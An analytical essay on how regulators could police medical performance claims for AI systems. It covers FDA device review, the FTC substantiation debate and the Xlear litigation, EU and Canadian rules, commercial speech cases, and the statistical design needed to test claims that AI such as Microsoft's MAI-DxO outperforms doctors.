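Provider groups wanted the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This position is sensible, and it weakens the case for the decision-support exclusion, which depends on doctors being able to judge a recommendation for themselves. If they can't, more software for doctors should go through review.

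The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. It had gone further when it lobbied Congress in April. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the association wanted limits on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness, with FDA review when their output functions as clinical care. It also wanted to ban companies from portraying chatbots as licensed clinicians.

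The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs. It wanted the FDA to determine first whether each function is a device, and to give objective criteria with worked examples for placing a function on the grid. Without such criteria, it argued, small differences in how a company describes its product could lead to very different obligations, and companies would design around the boundaries instead of the risks. The Chamber also opposed treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication.

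The Chamber also objected to the term "competency" because it could imply that a system has general, humanlike ability. It preferred tests of specific tasks. The objection matters for advertising because, if the FDA said that a device had passed a competency assessment modeled on medical training, the company could easily turn that statement into a superiority claim.

The Chamber's members include developers of the underlying models, and its letter drew on their views. UpDoc, which sells a finished medical product, an AI that follows up with patients between visits, praised the discussion paper. Its chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors followed by a reactive crackdown. UpDoc has a stake in this because the FDA has already reviewed its product, clearing it in December 2025. According to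 Innolitics, the product's language model holds the conversation while a fixed protocol operates inside it.

Device makers are less keen on compulsory monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that the industry group AdvaMed, commenting on an earlier FDA request, opposed universal requirements and argued that existing quality rules were enough. The proposed exchange makes sense only if the monitoring is binding. Otherwise, companies get an easier review, because they can enter the market with less evidence and then choose their own monitoring.

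### Whether review would produce better claims

The best argument for device review is its timing. The FTC usually learns of a bad claim after people have relied on it, whereas a device maker has to define its product's use and show its evidence to specialists at the FDA before the first sale. The FDA then publishes a summary that anyone can compare with the company's claims. If the FDA has authorized an AI tool for telling doctors which adults with a cough need an X-ray, a rival or a journalist can see that advertising it as able to diagnose lung cancer goes further than the authorization.

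However, review is less demanding than many people assume. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. FDA rules forbid companies from presenting this clearance as official approval, because buyers could take it as proof that the product works well. Clearance also does not cover the wording of most later advertisements.

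Slow review is a problem, though change control plans reduce it. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) application within 90 days and an application for a new type of device within 150, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. A company that replaces its model every four months could spend much of each version's life waiting for a decision, unless its change control plan covered the replacement.

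General models are harder still to review. The law allows the FDA to regulate one function of a product without regulating the others, which works when a phone has a separate heart-rhythm app. In Larch, the same model answers questions about coughs and tax returns, and a user can ask about both in one conversation. Reviewing "the medical function" would mean reviewing nearly everything that affects the model's answers.

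The intended-use test also gives companies a reason not to describe what people really do with their assistants. Larch's maker can write "not for diagnosis or treatment" in its terms and "94% on the medical licensing exam" in its headline. Because the headline names no disease and promises no diagnosis, the company can argue that Larch is not a device, even though readers conclude that it is good at medicine. A rival that honestly says "Larch-2 checks whether your cough is pneumonia" has to go through review.

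The FDA could reduce this incentive with the regulation it already has. Advertising and known uses are both evidence of intent, so the agency could treat an exam score as part of a medical promotion when it appears next to a button that invites questions about symptoms. It doesn't appear to have tried this against a large general-purpose assistant. Under the AMA's proposal, the software's output would trigger review, and a disclaimer would no longer help. But nearly every capable assistant will give personal medical advice when asked, so most would need review even if no one had promoted them for medicine.

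Promotion seems the better trigger for device review, with an exception for scientific publication. A company that uses an exam result to attract patients should have to show the FDA evidence about patients, but reporting the result in a journal should not require it to submit its model. Review would add little for a test score presented without any medical promise.

### Article 7 in Europe

The European Union regulates device claims more directly. Article 7 of its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, bans labels, instructions and advertising from using text, names, pictures or other signs that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A company breaks the rule if it claims a device has properties it lacks, creates a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, fails to mention a likely risk, or suggests uses beyond the purpose for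 which the device was assessed.

This last prohibition links what a maker may advertise to what was reviewed. In the United States, either the FDA or the FTC may handle a similar overstatement, depending on the type of device and where the claim appears. In Europe, a national authority can apply Article 7 in all these cases. Makers there must also have clinical evidence for the device's stated purpose. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent certification body checks that evidence before sale.

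But Article 7 bans misleading claims only about devices. European law also classifies a product by the purpose its manufacturer states, including in promotional material, and under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in health care. Larch's maker could sell it in Paris as a general assistant and advertise the exam score, and the French authorities would have to rely on ordinary consumer law. If the company advertised that Larch could detect pneumonia, it would need to have Larch assessed as a device, and Article 7 would apply to every later advertisement.

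## The view that regulators should have to prove a claim false

The fourth camp would let a company say what it liked about its product, and the government would have to prove a statement false before acting. Under device review, the company would instead have to show a regulator its evidence before promoting the product for medical use.

The fullest arguments for making regulators prove a claim false come from sellers of supplements and nasal sprays, not AI companies. Their main text is Alliance for Natural Health USA's *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025). The lawyer Jonathan Emord sent it to the FTC for the Alliance, an advocacy group for makers and users of health products, and for two companies, Xlear and Better Way Health.

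The petitioners start from the wording of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive advertising but doesn't mention evidence. They argue that an advertiser with no evidence might still be right, and a true statement isn't deceptive, so the FTC can't infer deception from a lack of evidence and has to produce evidence of its own. They think the First Amendment requires the same, because the government must justify any burden on speech. They accept that, under their reading, if an advertiser "throws caution to the wind" and makes a health claim with no evidence at all, the FTC is "powerless" to respond unless it can prove deception. They would leave it to public debate to test the claim.

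They would also make it much harder for the FTC to start a case. Before demanding a company's documents, the agency would need peer-reviewed evidence that the claim is deceptive. It would also need direct evidence that most consumers relied on the claim and suffered physical or financial injury. To show that an advertisement implies a claim, it would need a survey in which more than half of consumers understood the advertisement that way, whereas a significant minority is enough today. If a disclaimer could cure the deception, the FTC would have to accept one.

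One argument for this view is that defending a claim is expensive. Nathan Jones, who founded Xlear, says he spent $3 million fighting the FTC before the government dropped its suit, according to KFF Health News. A smaller company might withdraw a true claim instead of spending that much. The D.C. Circuit was also concerned about losing true claims when it reduced the number of clinical trials required in the POM Wonderful case from two to one.

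The argument is weakest where it assumes that an unsupported claim deceives nobody if it turns out to be true. The FTC answered in 1984 that a factual claim also implies a good reason for making it, which is truer of some claims than of others. "Larch can help you prepare for a doctor's visit" implies very little testing. "Larch is right 94% of the time" implies that somebody measured its accuracy, and "clinically proven" is an explicit claim of testing. Even under the petitioners' rule, the FTC could prove an establishment claim false by showing that the company never ran the study. AI companies often advertise with numbers, so for them the two rules differ less than the petition suggests.

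### Xlear's lawsuit

In 2021 the FTC sued Xlear for advertising that its nasal spray prevented and treated COVID-19. The government dropped the case in March 2025 and cannot bring the same case again. Xlear then sued the FTC in federal court in Utah. It argued that the FTC Act has never made a claim unlawful merely because the FTC considers it unsubstantiated, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements* (2025). Xlear asked the judge to declare that the Act does not require substantiation or, failing that, that it does not require randomized trials.

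Xlear relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and to find the best reading themselves. Rob Housman, Xlear's lead lawyer, argued in a company press release that the FTC's reading is far from the best one, since the Act "says nothing about requiring substantiation." Reed Smith's *no substantiation no problem* warned that a win for Xlear would upend more than 50 years of FTC law.

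Judge David Barlow dismissed the suit on July 27, 2026, without deciding whether Xlear was right. Whether an advertisement is deceptive depends on its content, and Xlear was asking about advertisements it had not yet run. *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge found no final FTC action he could review. The FTC's 2022 guidance has no legal force, and its 2020 warning letter to Xlear concerned old claims.

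Xlear replied that it was challenging the requirement as a whole. To win that challenge, it had to show that the Act never requires a health claim to have support, and the judge found that it hadn't. *Loper Bright* didn't help Xlear, because the judge was deciding only whether the dispute was ready for a court, not interpreting the Act.

He dismissed the case without prejudice, so the argument can be made again. Gordon and his co-authors, lawyers at Venable, expect another company to raise it as a defense when the FTC sues. *Challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, points to a pending case in Texas, described below, where the question is already ripe.

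*Loper Bright* probably helps advertisers less than Xlear hoped. A judge who no longer defers to the FTC may still conclude that the agency's reading is the best one, because "deceptive" can naturally cover a seller who implies knowledge it doesn't have. The Supreme Court also said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on deference. Several appeals courts have upheld FTC orders that depend on the substantiation doctrine, and trial judges in those circuits have to follow those rulings.

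### Intuit and Slaughter

Two other rulings in 2026 changed the FTC but not the substantiation standard it applies. The FTC has long tried some advertising cases, including the pain cream and pomegranate juice cases, before its own administrative law judges, whose decisions can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a federal court. In March, in *Intuit v. FTC*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an order that stopped Intuit from advertising its TurboTax service as "free." Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) explains that the judges reasoned that the FTC's false advertising cases derive from common-law fraud, so the Constitution requires a court to decide them.

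The FTC can still sue in federal court, but it loses the deference that appeals courts give its commissioners' findings. In the POM case, the appeals judges asked only whether the record supported the commissioners' finding about what experts require. At a federal trial, a judge would make that finding after hearing both sides' experts. In a case about Larch, the judge might have to choose between a cardiologist who wants a clinical trial and a computer scientist who thinks a benchmark is enough.

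The ruling also makes it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from using its general power to sue for that purpose. If a company hadn't broken a specific rule or another statute, the FTC could still pursue refunds through its administrative process, but the Fifth Circuit has now closed that route for false advertising in those three states. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded by asking Congress for new authority. Until Congress acts, a company there could profit from an unsupported medical claim and face little more than an order to stop.

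The comparison with fraud could eventually help the fourth camp. Someone who sues for fraud has to prove that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it or didn't care. The FTC rejects the comparison. Its *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in August with a Texas judge bound by Fifth Circuit decisions, quoted another appeals court's statement that a Section 5 claim "simply is not a claim of fraud" and added that the agency need not prove intent, reliance or injury. *Intuit* decided only who hears these cases, but defendants in Texas will surely ask judges to extend it to what the FTC must prove.

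In June the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from removing FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls the result a powerful tool for a president to impose policy priorities on agencies like the FTC.

The best new argument for making the FTC prove falsity is the risk of political enforcement. Under a flexible standard, the commissioners decide how much evidence is enough, and a president can now fire them over decisions he or she dislikes. An administration that disliked an AI company could have the agency find the company's evidence inadequate, and the company would struggle to show that the real reason was political. Requiring the agency to prove falsity would give the company some protection, but it would not stop the agency from leaving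 a favored company alone.

The worry has some basis. In May 2026 Judge James Boasberg in Washington paused FTC investigations of two medical societies that support gender-affirming care (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*, 2026). He thought the societies were likely to show that the FTC was retaliating against them for their speech. But he ruled with the substantiation doctrine in place, so changing the burden of proof isn't the only way to restrain a political agency.

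### Commercial and scientific speech

The FTC's substantiation rule applies to advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A scientist who publishes a weak study faces criticism from colleagues, not an investigation. AI laboratories publish research about the products they sell, often on their own websites, so the legal treatment of an announcement depends on whether it counts as research or advertising.

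In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered pamphlets from a condom maker, some of which discussed condoms in general. The Court asked whether the speech was an advertisement, whether it referred to a particular product, and whether the speaker had an economic motive, but treated no single factor as decisive. It held that the pamphlets were commercial speech even though they also dealt with public health, reasoning that any company could otherwise escape regulation by mentioning a public issue.

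Material that looks independent can be commercial speech. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a publisher sold a guide that rated nutritional supplements and claimed to rely on objective science. A supplement company alleged that the publisher had secretly skewed the ratings for money. The Ninth Circuit held that the guide could be commercial speech if the allegation was true.

In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a company that sold a drug for the lungs of premature babies sued over a journal article that favored a competitor's drug. The Second Circuit dismissed the case. The judges reasoned that a scientific conclusion can in principle be true or false, but that the law should treat it as opinion because scientists treat it as tentative and test it themselves. The ruling protects conclusions drawn from honest data on questions that scientists still dispute, as long as the article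 describes its data and methods accurately. It also protects a company that passes on excerpts from such an article, if they don't mislead readers about the article's conclusions.

*Guardant v. Natera* shows where that protection ends. Both companies sell blood tests that look for signs of remaining cancer. Natera made a chart comparing its test, Signatera, with Guardant's, Reveal, using figures from two separate studies. Differences between the studies meant the figures weren't comparable, and the chart didn't explain this. One doctor had told Natera that the comparison would be "a bit like comparing apples and pears."

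Natera argued that the chart was educational and that *ONY* protected it. *Court upholds nine-figure verdict in false advertising case* (2025), another post on Tushnet's blog, describes the evidence against this. Natera gave the chart to its sales staff for meetings with oncologists and sent it in thousands of emails. In a survey, 69.7% of oncologists took the email's main message to be that Signatera was superior. In July 2025 the trial judge upheld the jury's award of $75 million in damages and $175 million in punitive damages, and also ordered Natera to give up about $37 million in profits.

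The judge had told jurors that a claim citing a peer-reviewed study can still be false if the study doesn't support it, if the claim goes beyond the study, for example by comparing results that aren't comparable, or if someone fabricated the results. The challenger has to prove one of these. So the law already gives published science much of the protection that the fourth camp wants for all advertising, and Natera lost despite that protection.

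The FTC and four states have sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) in Texas over its guidelines on treating minors, in a case that tests how far advertising law reaches into medical publishing. The guidelines define a "strong recommendation" as one backed by high-quality evidence. The FTC argues that each such recommendation is therefore an establishment claim, which WPATH makes to families and insurers for its members' profit. WPATH replies that it published a scientific opinion in a peer-reviewed journal and that the government is punishing a viewpoint. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia support WPATH and warn that the FTC's theory could apply to medical guidelines generally, according to McDermott's *State amici warn FTC-led suit against WPATH could reshape clinical guidelines oversight* (2026).

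WPATH doesn't sell the treatments, so the FTC has to argue that it gave its members the means to deceive patients. The agency could do without that argument against an AI laboratory, because the laboratory sells the product its report describes. If the FTC's theory succeeds against a medical society, a developer will find it harder to defend a technical report as pure science.

### Four announcements about Larch

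Larch's maker might first publish a preprint, a paper its researchers post online before peer review. The paper names a product and the company has a commercial motive, but neither fact makes the paper an advertisement. If it is written for other researchers and accurately reports the model version, the cases and the scoring, *ONY*'s reasoning should protect its conclusions, even if they are mistaken.

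The lack of peer review is a complication because *ONY* concerned a journal article. But the Second Circuit protected such articles because other scientists can check and answer them, which they can also do with a sufficiently detailed preprint. They can't check a paper that withholds the test cases and doesn't identify the model tested. In the WPATH case, the FTC also counts self-publication against the defendant, so the preprint format may not protect a company.

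A launch post is much easier to classify. It names Larch and has a sign-up button, and the company wants sales, so all three Bolger factors point to commercial speech. The company may still quote the preprint accurately, but it goes beyond the study if the paper reports 94% on an exam and the post claims Larch answers patients' questions correctly 94% of the time. A chart can cause the same trouble as Natera's. Suppose it shows Larch at 94% and a rival at 88%, but the rival's figure comes from the rival's own report, which used different questions or allowed only one attempt. The comparison would be inaccurate even if both numbers were correct.

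Suppose next that the chief executive tells a podcast host, "Larch already diagnoses better than most doctors." FTC staff treat promotional interviews as advertising, and this sentence is a superiority claim that a study could confirm or refute. "AI will diagnose better than most doctors within ten years" is harder to regulate because it is a prediction and names no product. Not naming a product protects a small company more than a dominant one, since the condom maker's general pamphlets in *Bolger* were still commercial speech. The executive may also sincerely want to discuss the future of medicine while hoping to impress investors. If the company later puts a clip of the interview on Larch's sign-up page, there is little doubt that the statement is commercial speech.

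Finally, a health official might tell a conference that AI now outperforms doctors. The official isn't selling anything, so this isn't commercial speech and the FTC can't ask for evidence, however many people hear it. Larch's maker would need evidence if it quoted the official in an advertisement. The law is less clear if the company supplied the official with the claim. The FTC can act against a business that gives others the means to mislead buyers, as it did with a seller that provided misleading stem cell advertisements to clinics. But briefing an official is closer to lobbying, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

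Substantiation law therefore covers the launch post well, the interview partly, and the official's remark hardly at all, even though the public may trust the official most.

### Proving falsity without the data

Requiring regulators to prove a claim false works only if they can get the proof, which is sometimes possible. Outsiders could test Workado's AI-text detector because anyone could enter text into it, and the NOHARM researchers could test medical AI systems in much the same way. Guardant could prove its case against Natera because both studies were available to compare. The rule is therefore workable for claims about how a publicly available assistant answers written questions.

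Requiring regulators to prove a claim false works badly for Larch's note summarizer, which the company sells to hospitals as making fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries. Suppose the company has checked only 3,000 summaries and the true rate is 4 in 100,000. Under current law, the FTC can ask for the evidence, see that 3,000 summaries can't support the figure, and bring a case.

If the FTC had to prove the claim false, it would need its own sample of about 170,000 summaries. That sample would contain, on average, at most 1.7 severe errors at the advertised rate and 6.8 at the true rate. Five or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time if the claim were true, so finding that many would be good evidence against it. At the true rate, the FTC would have about an 80% chance of finding at least five. At three minutes per summary, checking the sample would take four people a full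 year.

The agency would also have to get the summaries and the patients' records from hospitals. It can order companies to hand over documents, but under the petition it couldn't do so until it had peer-reviewed evidence that the claim was deceptive, and that evidence would be in the documents it needed to order.

Benefit claims are even harder to disprove. To show that "people who ask Larch first get well sooner" is false, the FTC would have to run the trial that the company skipped. If the trial found no significant difference, the company could reply that it had been too small to detect a modest benefit. Because failing to find a benefit doesn't prove there is none, an advertiser with no evidence could keep making the claim.

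The petitioners trust the market to expose bad claims in the meantime. Rivals do have an incentive to do this, as Guardant did, but Guardant had only one competitor and a great deal of money at stake. Its case also took about four years from the complaint to the ruling that upheld the verdict. An AI company might replace its model ten times in that period, and outsiders might no longer be able to test the old versions.

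The fourth camp is right that requiring companies to prove their claims blocks some true ones. But a company with a true, untested claim can test it and then make it, while a patient who reads a false, untested claim usually can't test it and may never learn that it was false. This argument is weaker for small companies, which may not be able to afford the test and would then have to make more modest claims.

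### Canada and the European Union

Other democracies put the burden of proof on the company that makes the claim. Canada's Competition Act bars a company from making public claims about a product's performance or effectiveness unless it has based them on an "adequate and proper test," and the company has to prove that it did so. The Act doesn't prescribe a type of test. In a 2008 case about chimney-cleaning products, the Competition Tribunal held that the test depends on what an ordinary person would take the claim to mean. It also held that a company's size and expected sales don't excuse it from testing. The tribunal was stricter on this point than the FTC, which considers the cost of developing the evidence.

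Canada's testing rule applies even to claims that nobody has proved false. Rogers, a phone company, advertised that its Chatr service had fewer dropped calls than new competitors' networks. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had failed to test it in some cities before advertising there. The court later ordered Rogers to pay C$500,000. Rogers had also argued that the rule violated its freedom of expression, but the court held that the limit was justified.

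The Emord petitioners consider this result unjust. If Larch's maker guessed its error rate, advertised it in Toronto and turned out to be right, it would still have broken the law. The rule does solve the problem of access to data, because the authorities need to show only that the company made a performance claim, and the company then has to produce its test. Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to ask the tribunal for permission to bring such cases in the public interest, so a patients' group or a rival could try to force a company to disclose its evidence.

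The European Union took a middle course in Article 12 of its 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Member states must let their courts or authorities require a trader to supply evidence that a factual claim is accurate, where this seems appropriate given the circumstances and the interests of everyone involved. If the trader supplies too little evidence or none, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

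Article 12 doesn't expressly require the company to have the evidence before it advertises. A company that guessed correctly could commission a study during the case and win, so the rule avoids punishing true statements, which was the petitioners' complaint. It also avoids the problem of hidden files, because a French court could order Larch's maker to show its sample of hospital summaries and treat the error rate as false if the sample had only 3,000. The drawback is that hospitals may rely on an untested figure until somebody complains. That might be acceptable for a claim about how quickly Larch formats a note, but a hospital that believes a false rate of severe errors may already have told its doctors to check less.

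## What a claim to outperform doctors has to show

Whoever has the burden of proof, settling whether an AI system diagnoses better than doctors requires deciding what kind of test could show it. Microsoft made such a claim on June 30, 2025, about its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In the company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that the system had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians," and that it reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than the doctors did.

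The numbers come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper Microsoft published alongside the announcement. The arithmetic is right, but the paper supports a narrower claim than most readers would take from the announcement.

The study used 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. For each case, a doctor or an AI system first read two or three sentences about the patient, then could ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model with the whole case file supplied the answers. When someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, this model made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the line of inquiry was wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found none that gave away a diagnosis.

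MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to wasteful tests. In the main results, that model was OpenAI's o3. The system was compared with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed questions into the same interface and were right 19.9% of the time.

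King and Nori described MAI-DxO and the doctors as working "on the same tasks," which is only loosely true. MAI-DxO ran all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent and completed about 36 each. This difference probably didn't favor MAI-DxO, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Memorized answers also can't explain much of the result, because the researchers had kept the 56 cases out of development and the journal had published most of them after the models' training data ended.

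### Accuracy and cost

The announcement praises MAI-DxO for both accuracy and cost, but the system's best results on each came from different configurations. The table shows the paper's figures, with the AI systems scored on all 304 cases and the doctors on their 56. The costs are estimates based on one large US health system's prices. The last column is the cost per case divided by the share of correct diagnoses.

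| Who diagnosed | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

King and Nori's claim that MAI-DxO delivered both higher accuracy and "lower overall testing costs than physicians" is true only of the cheaper version, which got 79.9% of cases right. The version that got 85.5% right had testing costs 2.4 times as high as the doctors'. The phrase "more cost-effectively" is easier to defend, since even the expensive version cost less per correct diagnosis than the doctors did.

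Microsoft could have avoided the problem by advertising the results of one configuration. A single version of the system was correct about 80% of the time, four times as often as the doctors, at a cost a fifth lower than theirs.

The table also shows that most of the advantage over doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% without Microsoft's system. In the version without a budget, MAI-DxO was not significantly more accurate than o3, although it cut testing costs substantially. That AI outperformed doctors and that MAI-DxO outperforms o3 are separate superiority claims, and the evidence for the second is mainly the lower testing costs.

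### Which doctors, and what they could use

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. They reasoned that a search could have turned up the answer, since the journal's cases are online, and that the AI-written summaries some search engines now show might have hinted at it. King and Nori acknowledged that the doctors had also worked without colleagues or textbooks, and said this allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance."

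Those are good reasons if the purpose is to measure what doctors know unaided. But in practice, a family doctor who is puzzled by a case looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist, as the researchers point out. Microsoft could have allowed some of this while keeping the answers hidden, by giving the doctors an offline library of textbooks and guidelines without the journal's cases, or by letting them consult a specialist who hadn't read those cases.

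The doctors may also have hurried. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Hospital teams had already solved these cases, often with several specialists, and the study used the diagnoses the journal published as the correct answers. The study therefore can't show that an AI system outperforms doctors working under normal hospital conditions.

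The paper raises the question of whether researchers should compare advanced AI with individual doctors or with whole teams. For advertising, the answer depends on what the audience will take "doctors" to mean. A patient choosing between Larch and an appointment will think of an ordinary doctor with ordinary resources, so Larch's maker should test Larch against one. A company selling to a remote clinic with one generalist and no specialists nearby has a better case for comparing its system with a generalist working alone, though that doctor would still have reference books.

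Doctors' ordinary resources now include AI. Doximity's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports that more than 85% of US physicians are registered members, and the company offers its AI tools to members with the right credentials. Membership doesn't prove that a doctor uses the tools, but a comparison with doctors barred from using AI applies to a shrinking share of medical practice. If Larch's maker wants to claim that Larch outperforms doctors today, some of the doctors in its study should be using a rival AI assistant.

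### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The journal picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. They say they don't know whether MAI-DxO's advantage extends to everyday conditions.

The mix of cases can reverse a comparison. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a clinic and 20 of them have something as hard as the journal's cases. With invented accuracy rates for the other 980, the results might look like this:

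| | Hard cases (20) | Ordinary cases (980) | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 4 right (20%) | 931 right (95%) | 935 right |
| Larch | 16 right (80%) | 882 right (90%) | 898 right |

Larch would be four times as accurate as the doctors on the hard cases, but the clinic would still make 37 more mistakes overall if it replaced them with Larch. The clinic would do best by asking Larch about only the hard cases, if it could identify them. Nobody knows whether MAI-DxO would do better or worse than doctors on ordinary cases. A company that wants to advertise greater accuracy in general has to test its system on consecutive patients at ordinary clinics, including those with nothing wrong.

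King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO needs testing on common presentations, that it is only a research demonstration, and that nobody has approved it for clinical use. These caveats appear well after the opening paragraph with the fourfold figure, so they would give Microsoft limited protection under the FTC's net impression test.

Microsoft could answer that the post was not an advertisement, because nobody could buy MAI-DxO. However, the same post reports more than 50 million health-related sessions a day on Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, which would support an argument that it promoted them. A more accurate and still impressive headline for the study would be "On difficult published cases, our system named the right diagnosis four times as often as generalists working without references."

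### Who marks the answers

In Microsoft's study, o3 also graded the diagnoses. It scored each one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same as with the right diagnosis. The same model therefore produced and graded MAI-DxO's answers, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

To check the grading, physicians at Microsoft independently marked 56 of MAI-DxO's answers and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the grader on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. So the grading probably didn't distort the result much, though a check by outsiders would be more convincing, since Microsoft's employees had an interest in the outcome.

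The graders also shouldn't know who gave each answer. A grader who expects AI to do well may give it the benefit of the doubt on a vague diagnosis, and a skeptical one may do the opposite. Removing the names isn't enough, because AI systems often write longer answers than busy doctors and the length can reveal the source. Someone has to put all the answers into the same format first.

### Better than doctors, or as good

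A company that claims its system outperforms doctors needs a superiority test. Researchers measure the difference in accuracy between the system and doctors, then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data. If the whole range favors the system, the test supports the claim.

A company that claims its system is as good as doctors needs a non-inferiority test. Before collecting any data, researchers set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. The system passes if the confidence interval rules out a larger shortfall. The FTC faulted DoNotPay for not testing whether its "robot lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level, and a non-inferiority test would have been a natural choice.

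Suppose Larch scores 2 points below a group of doctors, with a confidence interval from 6 points worse to 2 points better. This result does not show that Larch is superior, and it shows non-inferiority if the margin was 10 points but not if it was 5. A company that picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore turn many failures into successes. A 10-point margin is also generous, because it could allow 100 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Larch's maker should set the margin by asking doctors and patients how many extra mistakes they would accept in return for a benefit such as getting answers at midnight.

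A narrower non-inferiority margin requires a larger study. If Larch and the doctors both have a true accuracy of 80%, a study needs about 250 cases per group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 10-point margin, and about 1,000 per group with a 5-point margin.

A company claiming superiority should also set a threshold beforehand for how large an advantage would matter, and publish the size of the difference alongside the claim. With enough cases, it could show that Larch is right 71% of the time and doctors 70%, and truthfully advertise Larch as "more accurate than doctors," although hardly any patient would notice the difference.

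### How many cases and how many doctors

Suppose Larch's maker expects Larch to be right in 80% of cases and doctors in 70%. The formula given earlier for trials also applies here. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each side needs about

7.85 × [(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.3)] ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 cases

The formula treats every answer as independent, as if 290 doctors had each read one case. In practice a few doctors read many cases each, and a good doctor will be right on more of them than a weaker one. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases each doctor reads and *ρ* is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between doctors. They divide the total number of answers by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent answers.

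The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.05. If doctors average 70%, this means an individual doctor's true accuracy typically differs from the average by about 10 points. The table keeps Larch's side of the comparison at 290 cases.

| Doctors in the study | Cases each must read | Total readings by doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 290 | 1 | 290 |
| 60 | 6 | 360 |
| 30 | 18 | 540 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | No number is enough | – |

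If the correlation between answers from the same doctor is 0.05, ten doctors can supply at most the equivalent of 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 independent answers, however many cases they read. Beyond a certain point, the company learns more about those ten doctors but nothing about others. It would do better to recruit more doctors and give each one fewer cases.

The company needs fewer cases if it gives Larch and the doctors the same ones, because only cases that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the measured difference. Suppose Larch alone is right in 15% of cases, the doctor alone is right in 5%, and in the rest both are right or both are wrong. The difference is still 10 points, but about 155 cases are now enough, before adjusting for doctors who each read several cases.

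Microsoft's study was large enough to rule out chance. The formula requires about seven cases per group to detect a gap as wide as 80% against 20%, and the doctors gave 764 diagnoses. The best of the 21 doctors was right 41% of the time, about half as often as the cheaper version of MAI-DxO. The doubts are about which doctors and cases Microsoft chose, and a larger study of the same kind wouldn't resolve them.

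### A comparison with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google compared its diagnostic chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with doctors at a Boston primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, one hundred adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched each chat live, ready to step in, and never had to stop one.

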